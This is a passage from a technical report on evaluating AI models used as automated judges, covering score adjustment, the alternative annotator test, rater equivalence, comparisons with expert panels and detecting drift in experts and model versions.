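Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can add. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

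Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils learned. Combining the models' ratings made them match the learning gains less closely. The choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the variation in error. That figure may be too low, because a class with unusually large or small gains will produce large errors under almost any model.

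### Shifting and rescaling the scores

The simplest adjustment is to add the difference between the experts' average score and the judge's to every score. A linear adjustment also changes the spread:

adjusted score = experts' mean + b × (judge's score − judge's mean)

The slope b is the covariance between the judge's and experts' scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. Suppose a judge and a panel of experts have scored five responses:

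| Response | Experts' mean | Judge | After a shift of +1 | After linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average squared error | – | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The experts' scores average 4 and the judge's average 3, so the shift is one point. The judge also uses too little of the scale, and the slope of 1.5 corrects this. The remaining error comes from two pairs of responses, 1 and 2, and 4 and 5. The judge gave both responses in each pair the same score, so no formula that uses only the score can separate them. Neither adjustment changes the judge's correlation with the experts, which is 0.95.

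Some developers instead stretch the judge's scores until their standard deviation matches the experts'. This keeps a realistic share of very high and very low scores but increases the average error, as described earlier. It also makes the scores too spread out, because noise in the experts' ratings inflates the standard deviation being matched. In the running example, the mean of four experts has a standard deviation of 1.10 after adjustment for severity, while the universe scores have a standard deviation of 1.00. This noise makes the regression slope less precise but doesn't bias it.

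Sunkavalli tested adjustments on ENEM essays not used to fit them. A shift estimated from 10 human-scored essays cut the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167. With 30 essays the error was 162, and with 100 it was 160. A linear adjustment fitted to 100 essays reduced it to 154. Matching the judge's whole distribution of scores to the human distribution did worse, with an error of 178.

These errors are still large. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average score would have beaten the typical unadjusted judge. Adjustment achieved so little because the judges' average correlation with the human scores was only about 0.52. At that correlation, the best possible straight-line adjustment leaves an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or 154, which is what Sunkavalli observed. Matching the spread of the human scores gives an error of 180 × √(2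 × (1 − 0.52)), or about 176, even with unlimited data, so overfitting can't be the only cause of the poor result from matching distributions, as Sunkavalli suggests. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, whose reliability is unknown.

Estimating the shift from 30 essays is nearly as good as using 100 for scoring a single essay, but not for estimating a group's average. With a typical error of 160 points per essay, the estimated shift has a standard error of 29 points (160/√30) with 30 essays and 16 points with 100. An error in the shift changes every score by the same amount, so averaging thousands of scores doesn't cancel it.

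At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. After a shift based on 100 essays, that share fell to 10%, but the share that failed on the human score and passed on Nova Lite's rose from 1% to 16%. The judge still disagreed with the human decision on 26% of essays.

### Revising the prompt or rubric

Changing the prompt can alter how a judge ranks responses, which a linear adjustment with a positive slope can't do. A prompt change is the better remedy when the judge misunderstands a criterion. Zhu's five worst checklist items are good candidates for one, and so is a rubric that asks for all the sub-scores at once.

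Another useful revision is to remove a step from the judge's task. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked models to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide the total by the text's word count. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. Replacing these with the true count raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47.

Anand compared a generic rubric with the original instructions for MT-Bench, which include reference answers and a scale from 1 to 10. The number of judges needed for a generalizability of 0.8 fell from 18 with the generic rubric to 3 with the original instructions. The judges agreed more with each other, but the developer would still need experts to show that the scores had become more accurate.

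The developer should finish revising the prompt before estimating a shift or slope, because a revision can also change severity. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall ENEM score instead of five sub-scores, severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. A new model version also needs a new adjustment.

Training a model on human ratings may mostly change how spread out its scores are. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to score answers about community health. The standard deviation of the models' scores rose from 32% to 107% of that of the human scores, but their average correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

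### Testing the adjusted judge on new responses and new experts

A developer who tries many prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true correlation of 0.70 with the experts' mean, and the developer compares them on 100 responses. Each observed correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so if the chance errors were independent, the best of the 20 would show a correlation of about 0.80. The actual inflation is smaller because all the prompts are tested on the same responses, but the developer can only find out how much of the improvement is real by testing the chosen prompt on new ones.

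Testing the judge on new responses doesn't show whether it has learned the opinions of the experts who supplied the tuning labels. In the running example, tuning a perfect judge to reproduce the four experts' settled views would raise its correlation with their mean from 0.91 to 0.97, but lower its correlation with a new expert from 0.75 to 0.70.

A shift also copies the panel's severity. With a severity component of 0.20, the average severity of four randomly chosen experts typically differs from the profession's by √(0.20/4), or 0.22 points. Scoring more responses doesn't reduce this error. The average of two new experts has a typical error of 0.32 points, so a gap of 0.4 points between their average and the adjusted judge wouldn't be unusual. Two experts can reveal a large mismatch but can't confirm that the judge's severity matches the profession's.

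If the judge does badly on the new ratings and the developer revises it in response, those ratings have become tuning data. The revised judge needs another test on responses and experts that the developer hasn't yet used.

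## Testing whether the judge can stand in for an expert

Studies of automated judges often conclude that the judge agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, and readers tend to take this as grounds for replacing an expert with the judge. The conclusion can be true, but the two agreement figures are often not comparable, because they compare the judge with the experts' average and each expert with a single colleague. The average is less noisy, as in the managerial study described earlier.

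### An easier target for the judge

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied how a chatbot responds to people in distress. They measured three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of who or what is to blame. Two clinically trained experts rated 60 responses, and two language models served as judges. The table shows quadratic weighted kappas. The "third expert" column is an estimate that assumes a judge as noisy as one expert, using the formula in the section on ceilings.

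| Behaviour | Expert with expert | Third expert with the experts' mean (estimate) | Qwen3.8-Max with the mean | Claude Sonnet 5 with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

On reframing, Qwen's 0.71 is slightly above the experts' 0.69 but below the 0.75 or so that a third expert would probably have reached against the same target. On endorsing, both judges exceed even the 0.48 expected of a third expert. That is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the 95% interval for the experts' kappa of 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64, and at the top of that range a third expert would reach 0.71. Chi and colleagues themselves warn that averaging the experts can push a judge's figure above the experts' agreement with each other, and that this doesn't mean the judge outperformed them.

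Other studies make the comparison without the warning. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five experts checked 135 of a judge's decisions on each of three scores. The judge's kappas with the experts' majority label were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, while the kappas between pairs of experts were 0.62–0.88, 0.82–0.91 and 0.74–0.90. The paper concludes that the judge is reliable because its kappas fall within the experts' ranges. But on the second score, the judge only matches the least consistent pair of experts, even though the majority label is an easier target than one expert's labels. The judge is therefore probably noisier than a typical expert on that score. The paper also reports the judge's kappas with individual experts, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. These can be compared directly with the kappas between pairs of experts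 and would have been a better main result.

### Leaving one expert out

For a fair comparison, the judge and the expert must be scored against the same people on the same responses, a requirement Resnick and colleagues call crucial. In the running example, the developer hides expert A's ratings, averages those of B, C and D, and correlates both A's ratings and the judge's scores with that average. The developer repeats this with B, C and D hidden in turn, then averages the four correlations for the judge and, separately, the four for the experts.

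The judge from earlier sections has a correlation of 0.77 with the universe scores. It correlates at 0.70 with the mean of all four experts, while two experts correlate at only 0.56 with each other, so the usual comparison makes the judge look far better than an expert. When one expert is left out, the judge's correlation with the mean of the other three is about 0.68 and the left-out expert's is 0.66, so the judge is roughly as good as one expert. With 100 responses, a resampled confidence interval for the difference would easily include zero.

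With only two experts, hiding one leaves only the other to compare against. The developer then measures how often the judge agrees with each expert, averages the two rates, and compares that average with how often the experts agree with each other. GDPval's figures, 65.7% for the judge and 70.8% for the experts, are comparable because both measure agreement with one expert's verdict at a time.

### The alternative annotator test

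*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the leave-one-out comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three experts and, in most cases, 50 to 100 responses.

For each response, the test first sets aside one expert and computes two alignment scores, which measure how closely the judge and that expert each match the remaining experts. For labels, the alignment score is the share of the remaining experts who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the square root of the average squared difference from the remaining experts' scores, made negative so that higher is better.

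The alignment scores give two advantage probabilities for each hidden expert. The judge's probability is the share of responses on which it aligned at least as well as the expert, and the expert's is the share on which the expert aligned at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both, so the two probabilities can add up to more than 1.

The judge doesn't have to match the expert exactly. An allowance, ε, reflects the time and money that the judge saves, and the judge beats the expert if

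judge's advantage probability > expert's advantage probability − ε

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the result could be due to chance:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is the expert's advantage probability minus the judge's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across responses, and n is the number of responses. A strongly negative t favours the judge.

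Running one test per expert raises the risk that the judge beats somebody by luck, so the next step is a correction called the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with

(i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three experts, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The judge beats the expert with the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and every expert with a smaller p-value. The judge passes if its winning rate, the share of experts it beats, is at least 0.5.

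### A small example with three experts

Suppose experts A, B and C each pass or fail the same 100 responses. All three agree on 70, and the judge gives the opposite verdict on 16 of those. On the other 30, one expert disagrees with the other two: A on 6 responses, B on 9 and C on 15. The judge agrees with the majority on 4 of the 6, 6 of the 9 and 10 of the 15.

When the judge contradicts a unanimous panel, it does worse than whichever expert is hidden. When A is the lone dissenter and the judge agrees with B and C, the judge does better than A. All other cases are ties. For example, if A dissents and B is hidden, the remaining experts, A and C, disagree, so either verdict matches exactly one of them.

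| Hidden expert | Judge closer | Expert closer | Judge's advantage probability | Expert's advantage probability | p-value (ε = 0.2) | Threshold | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.034 | 0.027 | No |
| B | 6 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.016 | 0.018 | Yes |
| C | 10 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.009 | Yes |

The winning rate is 0.67, so the judge passes. Without the correction it would have beaten A as well, since 0.034 is below 0.05.

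Yet every expert was closer to their colleagues than the judge was, and the judge contradicted 23% of the unanimous verdicts. It passed because the test requires only that the judge be less than 20 percentage points worse than an expert. With an ε of 0.1, the judge would not beat any of the experts. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which adapts the method to data without shared annotators, contrasts the method with the Statistical Turing Test, which checks whether a judge is indistinguishable from a human annotator.

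The choice of ε strongly affects whether a judge passes. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with an ε above 0.3, and almost none passed with one below 0.05. Setting a higher ε for experts because they cost more is questionable, since the tasks that need experts are often those where mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the developer can justify, and they include the harm from mistakes among the factors to consider. For a judge of medical answers, 0.05 or 0.1 seems easier to defend than 0.2, although a smaller ε requires more responses. They suggest 100 to 150 responses for an ε of 0.1.

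The test also ignores the size of each win. If an expert is one point off on a response, the judge loses whether it is three points off or only slightly further off than the expert. Although the test is meant to show whether a judge can replace an individual expert, it favors judges that match the consensus. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge gives the majority label or, for numerical scores, the experts' mean. Such a judge has an advantage probability of 1 against every expert, so the test suits a developer who wants to match the panel's verdict better than one who wants to reproduce the spread of opinion.

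To compare several judges, the paper recommends the average advantage probability, which is the mean of a judge's advantage probabilities over all the experts. It is 0.84 in the example. It doesn't depend on ε, and it is finer-grained than the winning rate, which can take only four values with three experts. But ties count in the judge's favour, so the average can be high mainly because the judge and the experts gave the same answers to easy questions.

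### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all six. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where annotators chose the better of two conversations.

Only three of the datasets used experts, and the test was harder to pass on those. With a plain prompt, no model passed the test on MT-Bench or on SummEval, which has experts' ratings of news summaries. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed it on the third, a set of replies to queer teenagers seeking support. Adding four scored examples to the prompt let two models pass the test on SummEval, apparently by bringing the spread of their scores closer to the experts'.

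A judge that passes overall can still fail on particular criteria. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features related to colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer should run the test separately for each criterion.

Trying many judges makes a pass less informative. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested 5,787 pairings of a scoring criterion with a model and prompt, or about 56 for each of 103 criteria. For 90 of the criteria, at least one model and prompt passed, but only 42% of all pairings did. The correction for multiple tests accounts for the number of experts but not for the dozens of candidate judges, so the judge chosen for each criterion needs another test on new responses.

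The winning rate also needs enough responses from each expert. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each. This was too few for any individual test to detect much, so the study reported the average advantage probability instead.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that conclusions drawn from the judge's labels will be right. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of how labels from language models can distort research findings, compared the test's results with the risk of a wrong statistical conclusion. The relationship varied from task to task, which is unsurprising because the test doesn't measure whether a judge's mistakes favour one AI system.

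### Do unreliable experts make the test easier to pass?

In the example with three experts, the judge could lose only on responses where the experts were unanimous, and there are fewer of these when the experts disagree more.

Suppose three experts use pass and fail equally often and are equally likely to be the lone dissenter. If they are unanimous on 40% of responses, a coin flip disagrees with them on half of those, or 20% of all responses. Each expert dissents alone on another 20%, and the coin flip matches the majority on half of those, or 10%. The coin flip therefore scores 10 percentage points below each expert. The experts' kappa is 0.20, and in general the gap is half their kappa. Given enough responses, a coin flip would pass the test with an ε of 0.2 whenever the experts' kappa is below 0.40, and with an ε of 0.1 whenever it is below 0.20.

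Calderon and colleagues seem to give two answers about whether disagreement among annotators makes it harder for a judge to pass their test. They write that high disagreement makes a pass less likely, but also that a developer could misuse the test by recruiting weak annotators. Their simulations show how both can be true. The judge passed more easily when only the annotators became noisier, but it needed more responses to pass when it became noisier along with them, because the outcomes varied more. With noisy annotators, adding categories also made passing easier, since the judge and the hidden annotator often both failed to match anyone and tied.

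The paper recommends always reporting how much the experts agree with one another, and using an ε of at most 0.1 and more responses when agreement is low. Including a judge that tosses a coin is another easy check. If the coin-tossing judge passes the test, or comes close, the experts' labels are too noisy for the test to mean much.

Lopsided ratings cause a similar problem. On SummEval's factual consistency criterion, the experts' majority rating was the top score of 5 for 89% of summaries. A judge that always gave a 5 would tie or win on at least those, and so would pass without reading any of the summaries. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models, passed on this criterion because it was the only one that gave mostly 5s. Its average advantage probability was 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other models. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues weight each response by the inverse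 of its majority rating's frequency, so that the rare low ratings count as much in total as the 5s.

If only one expert is available, the paper suggests recruiting less qualified raters and testing whether the judge or the raters come closer to the expert. This can show that the judge is a better substitute than those raters, but not that it is as good as a second expert. Weak raters again make it easier for the judge to win.

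### How many experts the judge is worth

Resnick and colleagues' rater equivalence is the size of the expert panel whose combined verdict would score as well as the judge, so it gives a number rather than a pass or fail. To calculate it, the developer sets one expert aside as the target, forms panels of one, two, three or more of the others, and scores each panel's combined rating against the target's. Averaging the scores over many random choices of target and panel gives a power curve, which plots expected score against panel size. The developer then scores the judge against the same targets. The judge's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the judge's score. A value of 1.96, for example, corresponds to a panel with two raters on 96% of the items and one on the rest.

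In the running example, with correlation as the score, the curve is:

| Experts in the panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another expert | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The judge with a true correlation of 0.77 would correlate at 0.57 with a single expert, which makes it worth about 1.2 experts. Because the curve flattens, the same gain in correlation adds more experts when the correlation is already high. A judge that correlates at 0.62 with a single expert would be worth 1.9 experts, one at 0.68 would be worth four, and one at 0.71 about eight. A high rater equivalence is therefore very imprecise, even if the correlation itself is measured precisely. With four real experts, one of whom is always the target, the curve also stops at a panel of three, so a judge above that point can only be described as worth "at least three".

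Resnick and colleagues reanalysed three published datasets. A classifier that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 4.24 raters, and to 7.63 after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. A classifier that estimated the credibility of news events was equivalent to only 0.48 raters. Asking one person to rate 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest would do as well. Reddit votes, used to predict which of two images people would prefer, were equivalent to 2.39 raters, even though most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

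Combining the panel's ratings badly makes the judge look better. The Reddit votes were worth 11.41 raters when the panel's prediction was the share of its members who preferred each image. With one member, that method predicts a preference with complete certainty, and the scoring rule heavily penalized confident mistakes. The figure of 2.39 comes from a better method, which uses the next rater's votes on other items with the same pattern of votes. For example, if the next vote was positive on 90% of the other items with two positive votes and one negative, the method predicts a 90% chance of a positive vote. Developers should use a method like this, or at least state how they combined the ratings.

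### Responses where the experts agree

A single figure for the whole calibration set can hide the judge's most worrying mistakes, those on responses where the experts have no doubt. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends splitting the results by how much the human raters agreed. One of its datasets was MNLI, in which five people labelled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The judge's label was the majority over 20 runs of Claude 3 Sonnet. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha for one half of the dataset.

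| Human labels | Share of pairs | Between people | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. It seems to do much better than people on items where they disagree, but it does worse on items where they all agree. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create the illusion that judges approximate the human majority. In a simulation, they found that even random labels could appear to agree with people better than people agreed with each other if enough items were uncertain.

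However, the comparison on unanimous pairs is biased against the judge. Selecting pairs on which all five people agreed makes the human figure 1.00, no matter how careless the people were. A sixth person would not have agreed with every one of those labels. Selecting the disputed pairs likewise lowers the human figure.

Leaving one person out solves this too, because the developer can select the pairs by the agreement of the other four. The published shares allow a rough calculation. If we hide one label at random, the other four are unanimous either because all five agreed (58% of pairs) or because the hidden label was the only dissenting one (a fifth of the 25% of pairs with one dissenter, or 5%). So when the other four were unanimous, the hidden person agreed with them in 58 of 63 cases, or 92%. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time, since it matched the majority on 89% of pairs where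 all five people agreed and 78% of pairs where one dissented. That puts the judge about four percentage points behind, a much smaller gap than the table suggests. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the same calculation gives 91% for people and 80% for the judge, so there the judge really was much worse on clear cases. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, is long out of date and the prompts were not tuned for it, but the method applies to any judge.

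When a group of cases is small or most of its labels are the same, percent agreement is safer than alpha or kappa. In one MT-Bench comparison, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of the 26 cases where they were unanimous, but alpha was −0.05 because the humans had preferred the same model in nearly all of those cases.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied what AI models do when a user challenges an answer. One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second labelled 100 of them. The paper reports results for the replies on which the experts agreed as well as overall. On whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. The researchers take the similarity as a sign that the distinction is hard for everyone.

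The replies on which the two experts agreed suggest a less favourable reading. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 replies, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those (44.9%). On the remaining 31, where the experts disagreed, it could match at most one of them, so its average agreement with them across all 100 replies was at most 46.5%, compared with 69% between the experts. The kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 did not show this gap because they came from different sets of replies. The judge mostly had trouble telling a maintained claim from a modified one, or an abandoned claim from a replaced one. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the labels into keeping or dropping the claim, the judge matched the experts' shared verdict 85.2% of the time. On the study's other questions, it matched them on 84–96% of the replies on which they agreed.

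### Comparing distributions of ratings

Some disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, and a judge that is meant to reproduce them needs a different test. With dozens of ratings for each response, a developer could compare the judge's distribution with the experts' one response at a time. With three or four, Elangovan and colleagues suggest grouping the responses by the experts' median rating and pooling all the ratings within each group. They compare the experts' pooled distribution, P, with the judge's, M, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

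JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/Q) + ½ Σ M log₂(M/Q)

Here Q is the average of P and M, and each sum runs over the possible ratings. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The final figure is the average over the groups, weighted by the number of responses in each. Suppose that in the group where the experts' median is 3, a quarter of their ratings are 2s, half are 3s and a quarter are 4s. The divergence is 0 for a judge with the same mix of ratings and 0.31 for one that always gives a 3.

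Plotting the distributions can reveal problems that a correlation doesn't. The experts' median coherence score was 5 for over 24% of the news summaries, but Mistral Large almost never gave a 5 and never gave a 1. A developer who saw this could try rewriting the descriptions of the extreme scores.

Pooling can hide a judge's mistakes, as the paper acknowledges. If every expert gives a response a 1 and the judge gives it a 4, the mistake may barely affect the divergence when pooled with hundreds of other ratings. A judge could even have a divergence of 0 by assigning the right mix of scores at random within each group. The developer should therefore report the divergence alongside the results by level of agreement. The developer also needs a human divergence for comparison, since the experts' own ratings determine the groups. To get one, the developer can hide one expert's ratings, form the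 groups from the others' ratings, and calculate the divergence for both the hidden expert and the judge.

### Matching the test to the target

Each of the targets from earlier in the report calls for its own test and its own human comparison.

| What the judge should match | Test for the judge | Human figure to set beside it |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's average or majority vote | Agreement with the remaining experts when one is left out; the alternative annotator test if the decision is yes or no | The hidden expert's agreement with the same colleagues |
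| A randomly chosen expert | Agreement with each expert separately, then averaged; rater equivalence | Average agreement between pairs of experts on the same responses |
| The distribution of opinion | Divergence between the judge's ratings and the experts' | The same divergence for a hidden expert |
| An authoritative standard | Accuracy on responses with established answers | The experts' accuracy on the same responses |

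## Detecting drift in the experts and in the judge

A judge that passes one of these tests in January may fail it in June. The company that hosts the model may have replaced it with a new version, or the experts may have become stricter. Both are drift, a change over time in how a judge or an expert scores the same responses. A widening gap between the judge and the experts isn't enough to show which of them changed. Possibly neither did, and the new responses are harder to judge.

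### How an expert's scoring changes

Suppose an expert scores four responses 2, 4, 6 and 8 in January. If the same expert scores them 1, 3, 5 and 7 in June, they have become one point more severe. Scores of 3, 4, 6 and 7 would have the same average as in January but use less of the scale. Scores of 4, 2, 8 and 6 would have the same average and spread but a different order, which suggests the expert has become less consistent. A developer who compares only the averages would notice only the change in severity. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009), a study of an American literature exam, therefore tests separately for changes in raters' accuracy and in their use of the score categories.

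An unchanged judge can look worse when the experts become less consistent. In the running example, the experts' inconsistency has a variance of 0.30. If that variance doubled, the highest correlation a judge could have with one expert would fall from 0.75 to 0.69, and the example judge's correlation would fall from 0.57 to 0.53.

Park (2011) simulated rater drift in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* and found that changes in severity barely affected how responses were classified, while changes in raters' ability to tell responses apart had a larger effect. The result for severity is reassuring only if a statistical model corrects for it, and a developer who compares raw scores with a fixed pass mark makes no such correction.

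### Why experts drift

*Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes drift within a scoring session from differences between sessions. Studies have found different directions of change within a session, although fatigue is an obvious possible cause. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews three studies of practical exams in which medical or nursing candidates move between stations. Scores rose by 0.88% per station in one study, or 8.8% over the whole exam, and fell by 0.14% per station in another. The third found no general trend. None of the three could rule out that the candidates, rather than the examiners, had changed.

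The responses an expert has just read can also affect the next mark. *A Review of Literature on Marking Reliability Research* (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013) reports that markers may give a lower mark after particularly good responses and a higher one after poor ones. Random ordering stops this contrast effect from favouring particular candidates. It helps less if all the responses in June come from a better AI system than those in January, because a panel reading mostly strong work may mark an average response down.

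Feedback and discussion may also change a panel's standard. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tracked the severity of essay raters over five periods, while team leaders received feedback on it and passed it on to their raters. The raters' severity drifted towards the mean. But *On the same page*, a study of general practitioners who assess clinical skills, found no evidence that feedback reduced the differences in their severity. The practitioners' estimates of their own severity became less accurate afterwards, so asking experts whether they have become stricter is a poor substitute for measuring their severity.

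### How much experts drift

Yeates and colleagues ran the most direct test, in an exam for 113 medical students at Keele University. Examiners scored videos of student performances between live candidates. Some examiners saw a given video early in their session and others saw it late, so differences between students couldn't explain a change in the scores. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 points in the first eight positions and 18.6 after that. The 1.3-point difference is small (0.35 standard deviations), but about 24% of all the performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for it to change the result.

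The evidence is not entirely consistent. Across all the scores, including those for live candidates, scores fell by an estimated 0.06 points per position, or about half a point over eight positions, but the decline was not statistically significant. The study also found no contrast effect, although earlier experiments on workplace assessments found one of about 0.6 standard deviations.

Raters in a large school testing programme showed no collective drift. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to short answers experts had already scored. The scoring software mixed these answers into the raters' ordinary work. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters' scores differed from the experts' by about 0.16 on average, and this difference hardly changed over days of scoring. Individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from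 day to day, and accuracy was slightly lower on evening shifts. However, the measure ignores the direction of an error, so a rater who went from slightly lenient to slightly severe would show no change. According to the same study, Leckie and Baird's *Rater effects on essay scoring* (2011) also found that individual raters' accuracy varied over time, and that novice and experienced raters changed in similar ways.

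A correction for an individual expert's severity can go out of date over months or years. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) found that such corrections in the clinical skills exam for American medical licences could lose much of their value within months and sometimes became counterproductive. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014 and likewise found that their individual severity and consistency were not stable.

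These changes can have little effect on the final results. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports a cumulative effect of less than one point on tests with scales 432 to 582 points long. A panel of four experts is more vulnerable to drift than a programme with hundreds of raters, because each expert's scores make up a quarter of the panel's average.

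### Five changes of model version

A judge can change overnight when the developer or the provider switches to a new model. Sunkavalli's audit included five pairs of older and newer models. The table compares their scores on the Portuguese essays, which are graded from 0 to 1,000.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
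| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five shifts in severity were too large to be due to chance, and they were not all in the same direction. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much more severe with the next. If a school had scored one class with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good class with Sonnet 4.6, the second class would have appeared worse by 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Sonnet's correlation with human scores rose slightly with that update, so a developer who tracked only the correlation would have thought the new version was a small improvement.

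Kappa moved in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would also miss the shifts. It stayed the same for Llama, probably because the older model scored 30 points above the human average and the newer one 40 points below, which are similar distances in opposite directions.

Sunkavalli proposes detecting such shifts by scoring the same 20 essays with both versions and applying a paired t-test to the differences. In repeated samples from the audit data, the test caught each of four shifts at least 86% of the time. It gave a false alarm in 4–6% of samples when the version had not changed. The 19-point shift in Claude Opus took about 100 essays to detect. Monitoring kappa instead caught the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50. Kappa also requires human scores, which the paired test does not.

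A provider can also change a hosted model without changing its name. To check for this, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection, with randomness set to the minimum. The only problem found was that one model had stopped responding because its provider had restricted access. A developer should therefore choose a dated version of a model where the provider offers one, and save its scores while it is still available.

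### Scoring the same responses again

The anchor responses in the calibration set can show which rater, human or automated, has drifted. Because these responses stay the same, a change in their average score must come from the rater or from chance. Testing organisations use the same logic when they reuse a question. Donoghue and Sgammato compare statistics for checking whether scoring on two occasions is comparable in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, raters rescored the first year's tests so that the analysis could adjust the second year's results for a change in the raters.

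Suppose a developer has experts and a judge score a set of anchors in January. In June, the same experts score them again without seeing their earlier ratings. The old and new versions of the judge score them too, with the same prompt and settings.

| Average score on the anchors | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Judge, old version | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Judge, new version | – | 6.5 | +0.3 from the old version |
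| Gap between the current judge and the experts | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |

The gap has grown by 0.7 points, of which 0.4 comes from the experts and 0.3 from the new version of the judge. The old version's score hasn't changed, so the new model is the likely cause of the 0.3. If the old version's score had also risen to 6.5, the developer would have needed to look for a change in the hosting or in the software that sends the requests.

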